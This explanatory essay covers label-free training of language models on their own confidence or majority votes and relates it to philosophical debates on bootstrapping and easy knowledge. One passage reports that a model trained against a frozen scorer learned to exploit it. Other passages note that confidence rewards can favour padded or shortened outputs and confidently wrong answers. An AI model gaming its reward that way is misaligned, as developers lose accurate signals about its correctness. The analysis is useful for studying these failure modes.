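# Is it legitimate for a system to learn from its own confidence?

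## What does it mean to learn from one's own confidence?

Label-free training continues a language model's training on questions without reference answers, using a reward computed from the model's own outputs. Depending on the method, it rewards outputs to which the model assigns high probability, or the answer that most of the model's samples share. In 2025 several research groups reported that such training can improve results in mathematics and programming. The practice resembles what epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call bootstrapping, an argument that a source is reliable based on a track record that the source itself supplied.

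Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. Five outputs give 408, two give 398 and one gives 418. The training program has no answer key, so it treats the most frequent answer as correct. It gives the five matching outputs a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0, then adjusts the model to make 408 more likely. A model's answer that training treats as correct is called a pseudo-label. The pseudo-label in this example is right, but if five outputs had given 398, the program would have followed the same steps and made 398 more likely.

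Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train models this way in *TTRL*, but with larger votes. They draw 64 answers to each question to choose the pseudo-label and use 32 of them for the update. The reward function takes a few lines of code. They write approvingly that the model "lifts itself up by its own bootstraps".

### Probabilities, samples and rewards

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along an output *y* gives the probability of the whole output, given the question *x*:

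$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the output and $y_T$ is the last. Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality.

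Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating, so one question can produce eight different outputs. Many chains of working end in 408, and the model's probability for that answer is the sum of their probabilities. There are too many to add up directly, so the vote serves as an estimate. Five votes out of eight give an estimate of 0.625, with a standard error of about 0.17. The same split among 64 samples would reduce the error to 0.06.

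The larger vote is a better estimate of the model's own distribution. A small vote can miss the answer that the model gives most often, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for questions with two possible answers, this risk falls exponentially as samples are added. But the model's most frequent answer may be wrong, and more samples won't correct it. Without outside supervision, the error generally goes unnoticed, because a wrong answer with a decisive majority looks the same as a right one.

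Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The split of five, two and one in the example has an entropy of 1.30 bits. If training moved it to seven and one, the entropy would fall to 0.54 bits. The same formula applies to the next-token distribution at each step of an output. Low entropy goes with high confidence. Confidence here is a measure of how strongly the model's output probabilities, or the votes among its samples, favour one output.

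Reinforcement learning, in outline, raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The program samples some outputs, a reward function *r* gives each one a number, and an update shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

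The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty, with weight β, on the distance between the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and a reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which limits how far training moves the model from the copy. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each output with the others sampled for the same question. In the example, the mean reward is 0.625, so each 408 gets +0.375 and each of the other outputs gets −0.625, before the algorithm rescales these values by the group's spread. If all eight outputs agreed, every reward would equal the mean, and the reward would not change the model. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one multiplication can also change its answers to others.

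### Where the reward comes from

None of this machinery determines what the reward should be based on. A ground-truth reward is given for matching a known correct answer or passing an independent check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Under this kind of reward, an output of 398 earns nothing, however many other outputs agree with it. In label-free training, the reward depends only on the model's outputs and probabilities. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sort such rewards into certainty-based ones, computed from the probabilities along a single output, and ensemble-based ones, computed from agreement across several outputs.

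One reason to want these methods is that external feedback is expensive. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), who use a certainty-based reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, observe that mathematics requires experts to annotate solutions and that programming requires comprehensive test suites and somewhere to run them. Zuo and colleagues expect labelling on the scale that reinforcement learning needs to become increasingly impractical as tasks grow in number and complexity. The other reason is that people may not know the answers. As models reach or pass human expertise in a specialised field, He and colleagues argue, people become less able to supply reliable answers at any price.

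The two reasons put a developer in different positions. If labels are merely expensive, the developer can still buy a few hundred, set them aside, and use them to compare the model before and after training. If nobody has the answers, that comparison is impossible, and the case for the training has to rest on how the method performed on questions that people could check. The published experiments use checkable questions. Zuo and colleagues, for instance, train on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions with known answers, which they withhold from the reward. Applying the results to questions nobody can answer requires assuming that the model's confidence relates to correctness there as it does on the benchmarks.

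### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can relate to correctness in more than one way. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or measured confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, however high or low the scores are overall. The table shows three invented sets of confidence scores for ten answers, six right and four wrong.

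| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
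| Calibration error | | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but it doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point with the same constant score in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Score B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who reads its numbers as probabilities will expect the wrong answers to be right 85% of the time. Score C is also calibrated (four of the five answers at 0.80 are right, and two of the five at 0.40) and separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

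The calibration figures in the table are values of the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main measure:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute it, one sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. Score B has an error of 0.37 with ten bins of equal width but 0.31 with five, because all its answers then fall into one bin and some of the error cancels. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note a further weakness, which is that a model can bring the error towards zero by reporting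 its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as score A does.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving them all, or pushing them all towards 1 without changing their order, leaves AUROC unchanged.

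Real models look more like score C than score B. Yona and colleagues review studies of factual question answering, in which AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. These figures are for factual recall, and mathematical reasoning may well behave differently.

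The distinction matters for label-free training because the reward needs correct outputs to score higher than incorrect ones sampled for the same question, while the eventual user needs the score to match how often the model is right. An AUROC computed across different questions, as in the table, is only indirect evidence of the ordering the reward needs. Vote shares give the user only a rough scale, since eight samples allow only steps of one eighth. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason for judging agreement by AUROC instead of calibration. A good result for one kind of confidence also doesn't carry over to another. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still print "I am 80% sure" far too often, or the reverse. Outsiders seldom see calibration results for either kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense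 found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

Whether learning from one's own confidence is legitimate depends on what "legitimate" means, and the answer may differ from one sense to another. In one sense, the question is whether anyone gains a reason to believe the outputs. For example, if someone reads "408" from the trained model and comes to believe that 17 × 24 is 408, we can ask whether that belief is justified.

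The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* defines justification as the right standing of a belief with respect to knowledge. A justified belief can still be false. Philosophers disagree about what gives a belief that standing. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable, while evidentialists hold that the believer's evidence is what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) takes the standard test case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power, and he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism counts the belief as justified, but BonJour thought that it plainly was not. A user who relies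 on a reliable model whose reliability nobody has checked is in something like Norman's position.

A defeater is a condition that removes, reduces or prevents the justification of a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who sees a widget that looks blue and then comes to believe that a blue light is shining on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The blue light is an undercutting defeater because the widget may still be blue, but looking blue is no longer good evidence that it is. Similarly, suppose a user trusts the answer 408 because all eight samples agree, and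 then learns that the training had rewarded agreement. This gives the user no reason to think that 408 is wrong, but it bears on how well the agreement supports the answer, so it is a candidate for an undercutting defeater.

In another, practical sense, the question is whether the procedure is sensible to run. That depends on the likely gain, the resources required and the alternatives, and nobody has to believe any of the pseudo-labels. For example, a developer might reasonably train a model on ten thousand unlabelled questions and test it on five hundred labelled ones, even if accuracy turns out to have dropped and the developer has to go back to the old model.

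"Legitimate" can also describe the model's confidence after training. The model may now answer 408 eight times out of eight where it used to do so five times, and one can ask whether users should trust the higher figure. This is a question of calibration, which can get worse even as accuracy improves. Suppose a run raises accuracy from 60% to 70% while the average vote share of the top answer rises from 62% to 98%. The developer has a better model, but a user who reads 98% as the chance of being right is much worse informed than one who read 62% that way on the old model.

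## How is confidence turned into a reward?

Training a model on its own predictions predates language models and began in semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In self-training, the developer trains a classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and trains it again on its more confident predictions as if they were true labels. In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimisation, which penalises a classifier for spreading probability across classes on unlabelled examples. In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee trained neural networks using the class they rated most probable for each unlabelled example as its label, which he called a pseudo-label.

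He and colleagues connect both methods to low-density separation, the principle that the boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. Imagine photographs of cats and dogs as points that form two clumps with a gap between them. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so a boundary that cuts through a clump produces many uncertain predictions. Lowering entropy moves the boundary into the gap, which is the right place if each clump contains one kind of animal. If the clumps instead separate indoor from outdoor photographs, the same training makes the classifier confidently wrong. In 2020 Eric Arazo and colleagues warned of a related problem, confirmation bias, in which a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels. One of their remedies was to keep a minimum number of labelled examples in every training batch, which label-free training cannot do.

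Later methods used no labels during the further training. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) name Tent as their closest predecessor. Tent adapts a trained image classifier to new data by minimising the entropy of its predictions on that data. In 2022 Huang and colleagues applied self-training to language models by taking a majority vote among sampled solutions and fine-tuning on the solutions that reached the winning answer. With language models, though, there is no obvious gap in the data between answering 408 and answering 398. The newer rewards depend more directly on the assumption that confident outputs are right more often than unconfident ones.

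### Rewards from certainty

Certainty-based rewards score one output at a time. In the formulas below, $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives token *v* at step *t*, $y_t$ is the token sampled at that step, *T* is the output length and *V* is the vocabulary size.

| Reward | Formula for one output |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\bigl(V\,p_t(v)\bigr)$ |
| Negative token-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ |
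| Log-probability of the output | $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Probability of the output | $\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$ |

Self-certainty is the average distance of the model's next-token distributions from the uniform distribution *U*, in which every token is equally likely. The distance at step *t* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the model's distribution at that step. If the vocabulary had only four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty at that step would be $-\frac{1}{4}(\log 2.8 + 3\log 0.4)$, or about 0.43 nats, using natural logarithms. The table compares this distribution with two others in the same unit.

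| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0.001 | 1.17 | 1.11 |

Both measures rank 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 as more confident than 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, but they rank the last row differently. Self-certainty gives that row the highest score because it weights all tokens equally, so one token with almost no probability has a large effect. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so that token has little effect and the result mainly reflects the three-way tie. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that entropy corresponds to the same divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U)$, which equals $\log V$ minus the entropy.

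Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced self-certainty as a way to choose among finished outputs without any training. They drew 64 samples per question from a Llama model on fairly hard competition mathematics and found that correct outputs had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. But on mathematics with clear final answers, picking the output with the highest score gave fewer right answers than a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as a training reward in a method called Intuitor. Prabhudesai and colleagues use negative token-level entropy as the reward, as do Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*.

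Rewarding an output's log-probability favors short outputs. The output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so longer outputs score lower. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have about 0.00003. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the log-probability by the length, which gives both outputs the same score of −0.105. That creates the opposite incentive, since adding ten easy tokens at 0.99 each to the short output raises its average to −0.058. Zhao and colleagues trained with both versions and found that outputs got shorter with the total log-probability and longer with the average.

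A newer reward has a similar problem. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, give higher rewards to outputs that produce smaller gradients. The size of the gradient is roughly how strongly training on that output would change the model. The average size fell from about 180 for outputs of 250 tokens to about 90 for outputs of 1,000, so padding an answer would have raised the reward. They multiply the gradient size by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the output, to cancel the effect.

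Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use the raw probability of the whole output. They arrived at it by asking what majority voting does to a model's distribution. If the reward for an output is its own probability, the average reward is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)^2,$$

which is the chance that two independent samples are identical. This is largest when one output has all the probability. In practice the reward is very small for long outputs: at an average of 0.98 per token, 500 tokens have a joint probability of about 0.00004. Li and colleagues also propose a smoothed version that adds a constant, for example 0.1, to the weight of each output. For outputs of that length, the constant far outweighs the probability, and all the samples receive nearly the same weight.

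### Rewards from agreement

Ensemble-based rewards compare several outputs to the same question. If $\hat{a}$ is the most frequent answer, the majority-vote reward that Zuo and colleagues use in TTRL for an output $y_i$ with final answer $a_i$ is

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The winning answer only needs more votes than any other, so 20 out of 64 can be enough. He and colleagues list variants that also take a vote on a rephrased version of the question or pool the votes of several models.

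Voting needs answers that a program can extract and compare, which suits mathematics better than open-ended text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, relax this requirement in a method called EMPO. They group outputs into clusters with the same meaning, where two outputs belong together if each implies the other, and reward an output with its cluster's share of the group:

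$$r(y_i) = \frac{\text{number of outputs in the cluster of } y_i}{\text{number of outputs in the group}}$$

Simple text-matching rules cluster the answers to mathematics problems. A small additional language model can cluster free-form answers, in which case the reward depends on that model as well as the one being trained, but still not on knowing the correct answer.

For the eight answers to 17 × 24 in the previous section, EMPO gives each 408 a reward of 0.625, each 398 a reward of 0.25 and the single 418 a reward of 0.125. The average reward is 0.47, which is $0.625^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.125^2$. This is the sum of squares from Li and colleagues, taken over meanings instead of exact wordings. The two families of reward are therefore more similar than their formulas look, but they differ in what counts as agreement. Two correct solutions with different wording count as agreeing under EMPO and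 majority vote, but not under a reward that depends on the probability of an exact text.

### One training step

Intuitor uses group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced for training with known answers. In the main experiments, each step takes 128 mathematics problems and samples seven outputs for each. The model then scores every output by self-certainty. For output *i* with score $u_i$, the program computes the advantage

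$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u_1, \ldots, u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1, \ldots, u_G)},$$

where *G* is the number of outputs in the group and std is their standard deviation. The update makes every token of an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The table works this through for an invented group of four outputs, with self-certainty and then majority vote as the score.

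| Answer | Self-certainty | Advantage | Vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 12 | −1.18 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 408 | 14 | −0.39 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 408 | 15 | 0.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 398 | 19 | +1.57 | 0 | −1.73 |

The two scores push the model in opposite directions. Self-certainty reinforces the wrong answer because that output happens to have the most peaked token distributions, while the vote reinforces the three right ones. The majority could just as easily be wrong and the one confident output correct. The algorithm uses the advantages the same way whichever score produced them.

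Self-certainty depends on every token of the working, so two outputs that both end in 408 usually get different scores. Majority vote depends only on the final answer, so a muddled solution that ends in 408 gets the same reward as a clear one. The vote gives no learning signal when the whole group agrees, while self-certainty usually still gives one because exact ties are rare. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so scores of 14.97, 14.99, 15.00 and 15.04 would give the same advantages as those in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with ground-truth rewards, this division gives extra weight to questions on which the outputs vary little in correctness. With self-certainty, it can turn a trivial difference in confidence into a full-sized update.

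The update maximises the following objective, averaged over problems:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Bigl(\min\bigl[c_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(c_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Bigr)$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of output *i*, and $c_{i,t}$ is the probability of its *t*-th token under the updated model divided by the probability under the model that produced the sample. The clip function limits how much one batch can change the model. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, and Zhao and colleagues set its weight β to 0.005. They regard this penalty as an important safeguard because the reward never checks the outputs against anything external. In EMPO, Zhang and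 colleagues omit the penalty and instead skip questions whose answers have very high or very low entropy. High entropy suggests that the leading answer is unreliable, while training on low-entropy questions gains little and risks overconfidence.

### A scorer that changes during training

In Intuitor, the model being trained scores its own outputs, which is called online scoring. Because each update changes the scorer, the same text can score 15 early in training and 19 later. The alternative is a frozen scorer, a copy of the starting model that scores all the outputs and is never updated.

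A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so scores from different training steps are comparable. But because the scorer stays fixed, the trained model can learn to exploit it, as it did in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. With online scoring, average self-certainty may rise because the outputs changed, because the model scores them differently, or both, so the rise alone isn't evidence of better answers. If every score in a group rises by the same amount, the update doesn't change, because subtracting the group mean removes the increase.

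Developers have the same choice with majority vote. They can take one vote with the starting model and keep the resulting pseudo-labels, as in older self-training, or take a new vote at each step, as Zuo and colleagues do. A new vote can correct an earlier pseudo-label if the model has improved, but it can also replace a correct pseudo-label with a wrong one.

Neither the reference model in the drift penalty nor the "frozen copy" in Li and colleagues' method is a frozen scorer, though both are easy to mistake for one. The reference model stays fixed, but training uses it only to measure how far the model has moved, not to score outputs. The "frozen copy" is the current model, which the program treats as constant while it computes one update.

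Wen and colleagues state explicitly that they treat the score as a constant. The program calculates the reward and holds it fixed while adjusting the probabilities of the sampled tokens. A developer could instead adjust the parameters to raise the score directly, by using negative self-certainty as the loss that training minimises. Zhao and colleagues found that this led to collapse, while training was stable when self-certainty was used as a reward. Agarwal and colleagues also test both methods with entropy, as a reward and as a direct fine-tuning objective on the model's own outputs.

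### Why certainty rewards lower entropy

Zhang and colleagues argue in *No Free Lunch* that self-certainty, token-level entropy and length-averaged log-probability all push the model towards lower entropy, despite their different formulas. For token-level entropy, this follows from the definition, because the average reward is the negative of the model's average entropy.

The result for self-certainty assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which every possible output to every question has its own adjustable number, or logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. Real language models share parameters across questions. In the tabular case, a small step to increase self-certainty changes each output's logit in proportion to its probability minus the uniform probability, so in general probable outputs gain at the expense of improbable ones. For four outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1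 and 0.1, the changes are proportional to +0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. A step of size 1 gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, and the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.70 nats. But the proof follows the gradient of self-certainty itself, as in the direct-loss version, whereas Intuitor treats the score as constant.

For length-averaged log-probability, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the model is updated by natural policy gradient, which changes each logit in proportion to the advantage. More probable outputs then get larger increases if the reward rises with probability. It does when all outputs have the same length, but it may not when lengths differ, because the log-probability is divided by length. Suppose a one-token output has probability 0.6, and a hundred-token output has probability 0.4 because only its first token is uncertain. The longer output has the higher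 average log-probability, so training moves probability towards it, and the entropy over the two outputs rises at first.

Both proofs describe small steps and leave out the drift penalty, which can slow or stop the fall in entropy. Still, Zhang and colleagues found in experiments that entropy fell steadily under all three rewards. They left majority vote for later work, and He and colleagues prove a separate convergence theorem for it. None of these derivations depends on whether the answer is correct, so they apply equally to a model that favours 408 and to one that favours 398.

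## Can a source of belief vouch for itself?

The standard example of bootstrapping comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne drives a car whose petrol gauge works well, but she has no view on whether it works and no evidence either way. In Barnett's version (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013), she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. On day one the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also believes that the gauge reads "full", and from these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right. On day two it reads a quarter full, and she does the same. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

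The table adapts Vogel's later restatement of the argument, which Melchior reproduces in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*.

| Step | What Roxanne supposedly comes to know | What licenses the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank is full on day one | A reliable process (believing what the gauge shows) |
| 2 | The gauge reads "full" on day one | Perception |
| 3 | The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full | Logical inference from 1 and 2 |
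| 4 | The gauge was accurate on day one | Logical inference from 3 |
| 5 | The gauge was accurate on each of the other nine days | Repetition of steps 1 to 4 |
| 6 | The gauge is reliable | Induction from 4 and 5 |

At step 1, Roxanne sees that the gauge reads full and simply believes that the tank is full. She has no belief about the gauge's reliability to use as a premise.

Each step seems justified under reliabilism. In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen uses a version that requires a highly reliable process and no defeaters. The gauge is reliable, so believing what it shows is a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight is also reliable, as is deduction from justified beliefs, and reliabilists usually say the same of induction from a long track record. She has no reason to doubt any of this, so she has no defeaters. On this version, then, her belief that the gauge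 is reliable is justified. Vogel thought it obvious that nobody could learn this about a gauge just by reading it repeatedly, and he concluded that reliabilism is false. In Briesen's view, Roxanne lacks an independent check, such as comparing the gauge's reading with a dipstick measurement.

Suppose the gauge always read an eighth of a tank too high. Roxanne would go through the same six steps and again count ten correct readings out of ten. A reliabilist can say that only the Roxanne with the good gauge has justified beliefs, because only her step 1 uses a reliable process. But Roxanne can't learn from the procedure which gauge she has.

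Accepting step 1 makes it hard to stop the argument later. Barnett points out that someone who stops it at step 4 must say that Roxanne justifiably believes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but has no justification for believing that the gauge is right. This conflicts with deductive closure, the principle that if someone has a justified belief and can tell that it entails something else, they have justification for believing that too. Someone who stops the argument at step 6 must say that Roxanne justifiably believes the gauge was right ten times out of ten, but should remain undecided about whether it is reliable. She would then have no good explanation for its success except luck. Some philosophers accept one of these consequences, while others reject step 1, object to the procedure as a whole, or defend the procedure.

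### Easy knowledge

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that rejects what he called the KR principle, which says that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. He used the term "basic knowledge" for knowledge that a person gets from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. If basic knowledge exists, people can apparently use it to establish its source's reliability with very little effort, and knowledge gained this way is called easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) names nine philosophers who reject KR, including Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and James Pryor. *Easy knowledge* (2005), a reply by Peter Markie, points out that Cohen's own solutions in 2002 allowed for basic knowledge, so Cohen was not simply recommending KR.

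Pryor's dogmatism shows why evidentialists face the problem too. According to dogmatism, if a table looks red to someone, that experience justifies believing that it is red, unless the person has reason to doubt their colour vision. They don't first need a reason to trust it. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision this way. Someone across the room holds up a card. It looks red, so he believes that it is red, and he infers that his colour vision worked. He does the same with a green card and the rest of the pack, then concludes that his colour vision is reliable. Here experience, rather than a reliable process, justifies his beliefs about the cards' colours, but the conclusion is just as easy to reach. Cohen observes that if red things always looked green to him, there is no reason to think that the test would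 reveal it.

Roxanne's gauge and the coloured cards are cases of easy knowledge by track record. Cohen also described easy knowledge by deduction, which takes only one look. In his example, he and his son are in a furniture shop, looking for a red table. The son worries that the one in front of them may be a white table under red lights. His father replies:

1. The table looks red.
2. So the table is red.
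3. If the table is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it.
4. So it is not white with red lights shining on it.

The step from 2 and 3 to 4 is valid, and nobody needs to examine the table to know that 3 is true. But this doesn't answer the son, because a white table under red lights would also have looked red. As McBride explains, the complaint is that the father can't find out that 4 is true by this inference, though he might know it from experience of furniture shops or by looking up at the lights. McBride gives a parallel case involving testimony. Danny says that he has a red table in his office, and the listener believes him and then infers that what Danny said wasn't false.

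The philosopher Peter Klein objected that statement 4 doesn't show whether the table's appearance was a good guide to its colour, because it is true of any red table, whatever the lighting. Melchior replies that adding one more premise gives a conclusion that is clearly about accuracy. Suppose someone reads 73 degrees on a thermometer and believes that the temperature is 73. If they also note that the thermometer reads 73, they can deduce that the reading is true. Roxanne does the same in steps 1 to 4, so her track-record argument already contains easy knowledge by deduction, which a rule against her final induction would not block.

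KR does not explain every case of easy knowledge. *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* (Jackson, 2018) describes Jonny, who sees a red table at an open-air market. Jonny knows that he is outdoors in daylight and that his colour vision and reasoning are reliable, so he meets KR's requirement. He then wonders whether the table is white with red lights shining on it. He could rule this out by remembering that he is in daylight, but instead he reasons as the father did. Jackson finds this just as bad, although KR doesn't forbid it. Jackson considers a different explanation, based on the order in which people settle questions. Someone who raises the possibility of red lights has to settle it before relying on how the table looks, while someone who never thinks of it may trust their eyes. Jackson's argument covers only easy knowledge by deduction, so it leaves open whether KR explains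 what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning.

### The problem of the criterion

One response is to insist that people know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out that KR alone does not require this order, since it allows people to gain both kinds of knowledge at once. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together as a system, can say that Roxanne comes to know the fuel levels and the gauge's reliability at the same moment, once her beliefs fit together well enough. She would still go through the same steps and gain the knowledge just as easily. To rule this out, KR would have to require that she know the gauge is reliable first.

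That requirement does little harm for a petrol gauge, because Roxanne can use a dipstick before trusting the gauge. It causes difficulty when applied to perception as a whole. Cohen sets out two claims that each look reasonable. The first is that nobody can have justified perceptual beliefs without a prior justified belief that perception is reliable. The second is that nobody can justifiably believe that perception is reliable without prior justified perceptual beliefs, because perception might have been unreliable and it seems that people have to investigate the world to find out. Together, the claims imply that people need justified perceptual beliefs before they can have any, so they have none.

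This is a modern form of the problem of the criterion, which the Pyrrhonian sceptics raised in antiquity. People disagree about every subject, so they need a criterion to tell which beliefs are true. But they also disagree about the criterion, and to choose the right one they would already need to know which beliefs are true.

Checking one source with another only postpones the problem. Someone might use touch to check sight, but would then have to establish that touch is reliable. People have a limited number of sources, so eventually they return to one they have already used. Melchior makes a similar point with thermometers. A second thermometer can check the first, but one needs a third to establish that both are accurate.

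Another way out is to deny that people have to investigate whether their faculties are reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought people know directly that their faculties are reliable, as a self-evident principle of common sense. But if people must know that a source is reliable before they can gain knowledge from it, they must first know that common sense is reliable, and they seem to have only common sense to rely on for that. Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, when a dishonest man would also say yes.

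In 2004 Crispin Wright proposed that people are entitled to take the reliability of their senses for granted without evidence, because no inquiry could start otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that this is a practical reason for trusting the senses, and that a sceptic can accept it while still denying that the resulting beliefs are justified.

Melchior argues that three options remain: accept easy knowledge, give up closure or accept scepticism. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers would probably rather make knowledge too easy than make it impossible.

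### Epistemic circularity

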